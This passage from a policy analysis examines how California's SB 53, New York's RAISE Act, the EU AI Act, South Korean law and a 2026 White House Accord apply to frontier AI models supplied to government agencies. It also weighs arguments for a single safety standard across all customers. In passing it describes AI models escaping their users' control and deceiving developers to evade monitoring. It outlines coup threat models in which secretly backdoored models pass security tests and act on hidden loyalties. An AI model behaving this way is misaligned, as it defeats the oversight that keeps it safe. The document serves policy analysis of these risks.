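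The exclusion covers harm from the government's lawful activities, but frameworks must still address other risks from models the government uses. If an OpenAI model runs on an Air Force network, for example, OpenAI's framework need not cover harm that the Air Force lawfully does with it. The framework must still cover the risk that an airman secretly uses the model to make a nerve agent, or that the model escapes its users' control, because neither is a lawful government activity.

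A government lawyer could read the exclusion more broadly and argue that running the model is itself a lawful federal activity, so every risk from running it is excluded. The act would then not cover even a military agent that spread beyond its target network and shut down hospitals. This is a very strained reading, because no one in government would have been lawfully attacking hospitals. But the act does not define "lawful activity" or specify whether a contractor such as Palantir counts as the government, so a company that wanted to assess fewer risks could argue for a broader exclusion.

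Only the US federal government benefits. OpenAI's cyber partners in Germany and Japan do not, and neither does a state police force.

The exclusion may make little difference to offensive hacking, because the definition lists cyberattacks only when they lack meaningful human oversight. If an NSA officer directs a model step by step through an attack on a foreign power grid, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, whether or not it is lawful. The exclusion becomes important when the agency lets the model run the operation by itself.

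### Public reports on models the public cannot use

SB 53 is stricter about publication than Anthropic's RSP. Under the act, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying a model to an intelligence agency therefore counts as deployment. By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report on its website giving the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

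Read literally, the act requires a public report on a frontier model even if only one agency uses it, on a classified network, whereas version 3.4 of the RSP probably does not require a public report in that case.

Two provisions weaken this. Developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a version is "substantially modified", so Anthropic could treat a lightly retrained Claude Gov model as the same model as its public parent. The act also does not count giving a model to a third party as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation clearly fits this exception.

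The NSA's reported "experimental" use of Mythos is harder to classify. An attempt to break into a protected foreign network tests the model, but it is also an intelligence operation. If the attempt succeeded and the agency kept its access, evaluation would no longer look like the main purpose.

A developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries cover only use inside the company and are exempt from California's public records law. If a developer's engineers used the same unreleased model as an intelligence agency, state officials could learn about the model's risks even though the public did not.

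### Where the act gives way

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents when necessary to protect US national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If a model's existence is secret, even describing the redaction might reveal it.

The act also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a Pentagon contract forbids a company to reveal that a custom model exists, the company does not have to publish a report on that model. A clause allowing any lawful use does not create such a conflict on its own, because it does not stop the company from testing a model and publishing the results.

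Google's reported duty to help adjust its filters could conflict with the framework it must follow under California law. If that framework promised to keep a filter on and the Pentagon used the contract to have it removed, Google would no longer be legally required to keep that promise. A federal agency can thus release a developer from part of a California law through a contract the developer signs, without going to Congress or a court.

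The duty to report safety incidents is more robust on paper. A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Such incidents include losing control of a frontier model, or having its weights stolen or tampered with, if death or bodily injury results. Neither definition depends on catastrophic risk, so the exclusion for lawful federal activity does not apply to them. A developer could therefore have to report an accident with a military AI agent even if the operation was lawful.

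However, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic has told the courts that it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The act does not require the Pentagon to tell Anthropic about incidents. Developers must also report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, but these can hardly occur where the developer has no controls or monitoring.

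California's attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum compared with a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have more effect, because developers often speak publicly about their government work. Anthropic's claim that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models predates the act. A company making such a claim about a frontier model today would need to do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

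### The documents with legal force

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP. Version 3.4 of the RSP refers readers to separate compliance documents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the framework's release to 19 December 2025 and lists cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control among the risks it covers.

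If an intelligence agency asked Anthropic for a model without hacking safeguards, the request would involve a risk that Anthropic's statutory framework covers but its RSP does not. The statutory framework may still permit the deployment, especially because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from the risks a framework must address.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that these frameworks must cover, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and internal use. The list does not include the treatment of government customers. But a framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", without distinction, so a company that exempted its government-only models would probably break the law. It would run less legal risk if its framework promised weaker safeguards for trusted agencies, because the act requires a developer to describe its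 safeguards and follow that description but sets no minimum for them.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's document, has a scope that closely matches the act's definition of deployment. California requires frameworks on the same terms from Google and from xAI, whose revenue counts together with that of its owner, SpaceX.

A developer can also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that expected to break its framework under a new government contract could therefore rewrite the relevant rule before signing, and the attorney general could then enforce only the new rule.

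### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill put "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

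The amendments bring the act close to SB 53. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, defines a frontier model with the same computing threshold and the same rule on counting later training. Because New York adopted California's approach to catastrophic risk, the exclusion of lawful federal activity should work the same way in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to start preparing for the new transparency duties, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably reuse much of their California paperwork. New York gives developers less time to report incidents, with a deadline of 72 hours.

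The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This could exclude a custom model that engineers in San Francisco retrain for a classified data centre in Virginia. But the connection to New York need not be strong, and a few engineers in the company's New York office might be enough.

### Exclusions by purpose in Europe and South Korea

The EU AI Act treats AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a tool for choosing targets, and a model is a component it is built on, such as Claude or Gemini. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

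Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as ministries, because it doesn't depend on the type of organisation. The word "exclusively" limits it. If a police force starts using a military translation tool to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. A product sold to both armies and hospitals is in scope from the start.

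The article does not mention models. If OpenAI retrains a model for the French defence ministry, which uses it only for military intelligence, the ministry's finished tool is exempt. It is unclear whether OpenAI must still assess the model inside it.

The wording suggests that OpenAI would have to do so. The exclusion for scientific research in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters mentioned models when they wanted to exclude them. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also treat a model as the same model after its developer trains it further. Under that approach, the French version would be a branch of a model that the Act already covers.

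The opposing argument is that the exclusion is meant to protect the member states' power over national security. The EU treaties leave that power to them, and Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act repeats that the Act does not affect it. If a model has only military uses, duties on the model indirectly regulate military work. A report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, might also reveal what French intelligence can do.

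The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this reservation narrowly. In *Privacy International* (2020), it held that EU privacy law applied to a British rule requiring telecoms companies to hand data to intelligence agencies, because the rule governed what private companies had to do. The same reasoning would support applying the model duties to OpenAI. But the AI Act's exclusion is broader than the one in that case because it expressly covers private companies, at least for AI systems.

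The argument for coverage is strongest if the developer also sells the model commercially in Europe, because it has to assess that model anyway, and weakest if the model is built for a single security agency and supplied to nobody else.

The EU AI Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market. A model that runs only in US government data centres, such as Claude Gov, is not on that market, so the Act does not cover it, however Article 2(3) applies to models. It does cover the public model that Claude Gov is based on if Anthropic sells that model in Europe.

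The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the model duties. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and gives the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the chapter into a sample policy for a hypothetical developer. Signing is voluntary, and the code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so it cannot cover a deployment that the Act excludes. It doesn't settle the question about military models either.

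South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI used solely for national defence or security in cases that a presidential decree specifies. The exclusion refers to AI in general, which makes the European argument about the underlying model harder to make. A standard commercial model would still be covered, because defence is not its only use.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not a law. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

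- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

These commitments do not distinguish government customers from others, and "deployment" naturally includes supplying a model to an agency. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". This promise does not restrict a break-in that the NSA ordered, because the break-in would be intended.

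Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They will also announce a roadmap for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

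Classified deployments would be hard to audit. The accord calls for checking whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". At the Pentagon, Anthropic's auditor could confirm that the company had no monitoring but could not find out what the department's own staff were doing. An auditor with security clearances and the department's permission could learn more, but the published commitments do not require the government to grant either.

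The accord also lacks signatures from half of the companies with classified-network agreements. OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and SpaceX are among its six signatories, but Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection are not.

The officials who follow up the commitments have a stake in whether they apply to government deployments. Stan reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the dispute with Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs. They know more than most officials about how agencies use these models, but they also represent the customers. An auditor who reported that a military deployment lacked safeguards would be reporting on their departments as well as the developer.

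### The three cases under each law

The table assumes that the model in each case exceeds the relevant computing threshold.

| Law or agreement | A. Standard model, government cloud | B. Retrained model, classified network | C. Unreleased model, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, US agency | Covered; the report on the public release should suffice | Covered; a new report only if the version is "substantially modified" | Covered unless the agency is mainly evaluating the model; a federal contract may prevent a public report |
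| RAISE Act, US agency (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in Case B |
| EU AI Act, US agency | The public model is covered if sold in Europe | Custom version not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, European security agency | Model covered; a system for purely security use is exempt | Model probably covered; system exempt | Model disputed; system exempt |
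| South Korean act, Korean security agency | Model covered | Excluded if the decree includes it | Excluded if the decree includes it |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Covered | Covered, but hard to audit | Covered, but hard to audit |

In Case A, the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 if a developer's framework promised that classifiers would run wherever customers used a model, and they did not run on a government cloud. The contractor traffic that Anthropic left unfiltered until April 2026 is a weaker example. The act was in force for the last months of that period, but the contractors had access mainly to help develop the models, which the act does not count as deployment.

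The exclusion in Case C covers only "lawful" federal activity, so it removes more of the risk in cybersecurity than in biology. Much offensive hacking by intelligence agencies is legal under US law. However, US law bans the development of biological weapons, so a secret federal programme to make them would not be excluded, and a developer's framework would have to take the risk into account. Biodefence research is lawful, but an accident or theft during it might not be excluded.

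## Arguments for and against one standard for all customers

Even where a law exempts government work, a developer can choose to hold its government models to the same standard as its other models. One standard means the same tests and the same limit on risk for every customer, though safeguards can differ. Under separate rules, the government would decide how much testing and protection its own models need.

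Few people have directly argued about whether one standard should apply to all customers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the field, acknowledges that military uses bring their own risks but does not cover them. Most of the relevant writing is about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits or the danger AI poses to democracy. Some of those arguments apply to safety frameworks better than others.

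### Risks that stay the same

A misaligned model is dangerous on a military network as well as on a commercial one, and a thief can misuse stolen weights wherever they came from. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that foundation models in defence systems must meet established risk thresholds, as other safety-critical technology does. It warns of a race to the bottom in which lower thresholds speed up military adoption but weaken US national security. The risk may even be higher with government customers, since Anthropic attributed most of the sabotage risk from use outside AI developers to governments.

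The Pentagon has its own reason to worry about tampering with models. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). Someone would have to test the version the department receives, because permission to use a model for every lawful purpose would not protect against such tampering.

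The department could do this itself, and the president told agencies in the June memorandum to test the AI they adopt. But the developer knows how it trained the model and has usually studied closely related models, so an agency working alone would start with much less evidence.

### A state with unrestricted models

The argument about power is less concerned with accidents. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has so far needed many people to help, and those people can refuse. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which very capable AI could remove the need for them:

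- Political or military leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- The head of an AI project secretly trains models to serve that one person. The models pass the military's security tests and act on their hidden loyalty later.
- A few officials or executives have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, weapons development and strategy, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

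Refusals by ordinary people have mattered recently. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026) adds that soldiers and civil servants must obey the law and risk prosecution if they don't. By contrast, an AI system has no liberty or reputation to lose, and one system might eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies.

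Case C, the unreleased model supplied to an intelligence agency with its safeguards off, is a small example of exclusive access. According to Forethought, a recent executive order will give parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The full coup scenario requires far more than a month's lead with a hacking model. It depends on AI that can replace most of a chain of command, and no government is known to have given AI that role. Lesser abuses require much less. For example, cheap processing of surveillance data could let a government prosecute its opponents on a scale that was never practical before.

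The same reasoning gives little support for trusting companies as guardians. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how AI companies could gradually displace democratic institutions by using their internal systems to advise governments. If exclusive access is the danger, developers' executives need limits as much as military leaders do.

Secrecy makes mistakes and abuses harder to correct. When a public model misbehaves, users and researchers notice and complain, but few people can do so on a classified network. Biddle could report on the Pentagon's contracts in detail only because The Intercept sued for them, and Forethought points out that government contracts often require the company to retain no data. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" even in its public Risk Reports. There are good reasons not to publish what an intelligence agency's model can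 do, since the agency's targets would read the report too, but a cleared auditor could still read it.

### The case for leaving it to elected governments

In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael rejects Anthropic's limits as undemocratic, arguing that Congress, the president and the agencies make the rules and that no company should add policies of its own. In an August interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he compares a model to an aircraft, arguing that Boeing and Lockheed do not tell the military where it can fly the planes it buys.

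Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, makes the fullest version of this argument in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He warns that even a modest limit needs someone to interpret it. If a supplier allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody has to decide whether a carrier group off a hostile coast counts as defensive. A company that made that decision itself would control part of the military, and voters could not remove its executives.

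Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks Luckey's argument is good but makes a harsher one. He argues that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the United States will not tolerate a company that claims independence from it, and will either force the company to submit or destroy it. His prediction may be accurate, but it is not a reason to think the government's models would be safe.

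OpenAI accepts the democratic argument in its national-security principles. It says accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. It also argues that democracies need powerful AI because authoritarian states will develop it without similar commitments to rights. But it warns that putting powerful AI "in the hands of any government risks concentrating power". It hopes to reconcile this risk with democracies' need for AI by helping courts, auditors and lawmakers oversee the agencies that use its models.

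Defenders of a company's right to refuse reject the charge that refusing is undemocratic. Rob Wiblin considers that charge a mediocre argument that only sounds like a hard truth, and he fears a precedent that would let the government dictate how private companies operate. Declining to sell a product is also different from directing an army. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI*, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said she could see why a supplier that insisted on its own rules would cause trouble, but not why anyone should object to one that asks what the military is trying to do and how to help it do so safely. A developer applying a safety framework may do both, by asking about a deployment and then refusing to supply the model.

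#### Whether existing law is enough

Michael says the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the Pentagon has had regulations on autonomy for years. He told CBS News that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (*Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*).

The department wrote the regulations on autonomy itself, so they are weaker support than the surveillance laws. A March article in DefenseScoop (2026) called the situation a "policy vacuum", in which general Pentagon guidance takes the place of limits set by Congress. Forethought notes that the department could rescind its directive on autonomous weapons at any time, and that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military.

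Some writers who oppose a company veto also want new law. Thompson admits to "tremendous discomfort" about AI surveillance, because many old protections depended on the data being laborious to process. He wants legislation and stronger oversight. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, objects to leaving the rules to ad hoc bargaining between a department and its supplier. If they are right, the claim that public law already constrains agencies is more an ideal than a description of current practice.

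#### Safeguards that get in the way

Michael objects on practical grounds that commercial rules do not suit a military. He told DefenseScoop that operators might have 90 seconds to stop a hypersonic missile and no time to ask a supplier for permission. Pirate Wires quotes him as telling Anthropic that he could not "know every exception for a three-million-person department".

This is a strong objection to approving uses one at a time. It is a weak objection to testing, because a developer finishes testing before delivery, so it takes no time during an attack. Most of Michael's examples also concern usage limits. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens would not slow a missile defence, but it could easily obstruct a unit that protects troops from biological weapons.

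### Where the arguments meet

Michael's comparison with aircraft works well for decisions about use but badly for safety. The air force decides where its planes fly, but that doesn't mean the manufacturer can deliver them untested. Elected officials can authorize a commander to use a model against missiles, but that authority doesn't ensure that the model can distinguish a missile from a decoy or prevent foreign spies from copying its weights.

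Legitimacy has some bearing on how much risk is acceptable. A missile defence that fails one time in twenty may be far better than none, and a government has a better claim than a company to accept that risk for its soldiers. But officials can make that decision sensibly only if someone has measured the failure rate. The government's claim is also weaker when the harm could spread beyond its own citizens, for example if criminals used a stolen model to help them attack hospitals abroad.

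Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes a better argument for the democratic side than most of its advocates do. In standard engineering usage, a system is safe when society will tolerate the remaining risk. AI developers decide for themselves, in their frameworks, how much risk is tolerable. Extending a framework to the military would therefore extend a private judgement about risk, even if that judgement were good. A public standard would solve this problem, and it could apply to both government and commercial models.

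Supporters of one standard face a different problem, which is that the thresholds in current frameworks do not measure the concentration of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous behaviour. A model can therefore be below every threshold and still help a government compile files on its opponents. An alignment audit would not catch this either. Forethought writes that "even a perfectly aligned AI" would be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the balance of power between countries, not the balance within a country that a coup would upset.

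Singhal argues that part of the omission arises because frameworks treat the model as the source of its failures and overlook the people who direct it. OpenAI, for instance, counts the ability to self-replicate as a concern whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative. The test is therefore equally valid for every customer, but it provides no information about the customer who would give the instructions.

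A threshold for concentrated power would have to describe the deployment as well as the model. It might depend on how many officials the system replaces, who can give it orders, and whether anyone outside their chain of command can read the logs. Until developers add such a threshold, applying their frameworks to every customer would do much more to address misalignment and stolen weights than to prevent coups.

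### Proposals in between

Developers could test every model and let the safeguards vary with the customer. Michael might accept some of this, since he told reporters "We want guardrails" and asked only for ones tuned to military work. A framework could put it this way:

> We test every model and every retrained version against all our thresholds before anyone outside the company, including a government, uses it. We may replace a safeguard that a threshold requires if we record why the remaining controls keep the risk equally low.

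In Case C, this standard would have changed testing most at Google, which could not have skipped capability tests for a small private release. For OpenAI, promising equally low risk would be stricter than its current argument, which relies on trust. Anthropic would have had to justify removing the biological safeguards but not the hacking safeguards, because it has no threshold for hacking.

An explicit clause on governments would end the uncertainty about what the frameworks' silence means. For Anthropic, the simplest change would be to replace "publicly deployed models" in the scope of its Risk Reports:

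> Risk Reports cover every model that we make available to anyone outside Anthropic, including models that we supply only to a government.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind could add the last part of that sentence to their rules on external deployment. A developer could also add a clause that explicitly excludes governments. This would at least warn the public that the developer had made no promises about government use, but California's law would probably not allow such an exclusion in the separate framework it requires.

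With the inclusive wording, Anthropic would have had to analyse the agency's model in Case C. It could have redacted most of the analysis, but not secretly. The wording would also have clarified duties that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably already have. The agency could still have received the model with its safeguards off.

Confidential reporting would deal with what the public cannot read. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a weak form of it, since the company expected to share results for limited deployments with a US government body. A stronger clause would keep the customer from reviewing itself:

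> For each model we supply only to a government, we give the full test results and a list of active safeguards to a cleared reviewer outside the customer's chain of command.

The reviewer could come from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which Forethought wants to equip to audit AI in national security. O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with cleared staff and secure computers for assessing classified systems. Each party would have its own staff in the office. He thinks Congress should not rely on executive bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for these assessments, because they belong to the branch Congress is supposed to check.

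A reviewer in Case C would have known which safeguards were off and why. That information is still not public for the NSA's reported use of Mythos. But a developer can report only what it knows, and Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so the agency would have to provide its own logs. Forethought suggests a legal duty to log government use of AI, with software that flags suspicious activity to a congressional committee or a court. The reviewer would also need permission to take concerns to someone with the power to stop the deployment.

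O'Keefe goes further and proposes that Congress approve some deployments in advance. By default, the law would forbid AI in certain high-risk government functions. To use it there, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its guardrails, its authorised users and its test results. Congress would negotiate changes and vote on an exception as ordinary legislation. Officials who wilfully ignored the ban, and vendors who helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

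This answers the complaint about private vetoes, because elected representatives would hold the veto. O'Keefe concedes that gridlock in Congress could hold back the government's use of AI. Forethought takes that risk seriously for its own proposals too, writing that "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition".

Requiring congressional approval might still have changed nothing in Case C. O'Keefe suggests requiring it for criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. He leaves the full list open, but none of these functions covers breaking into foreign networks. His proposal would also approve development and testing in advance, and officials have described the NSA's use of Mythos as "experimental". An agency in Case C would need a vote only if Congress added foreign cyber operations to the list and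 defined testing narrowly.
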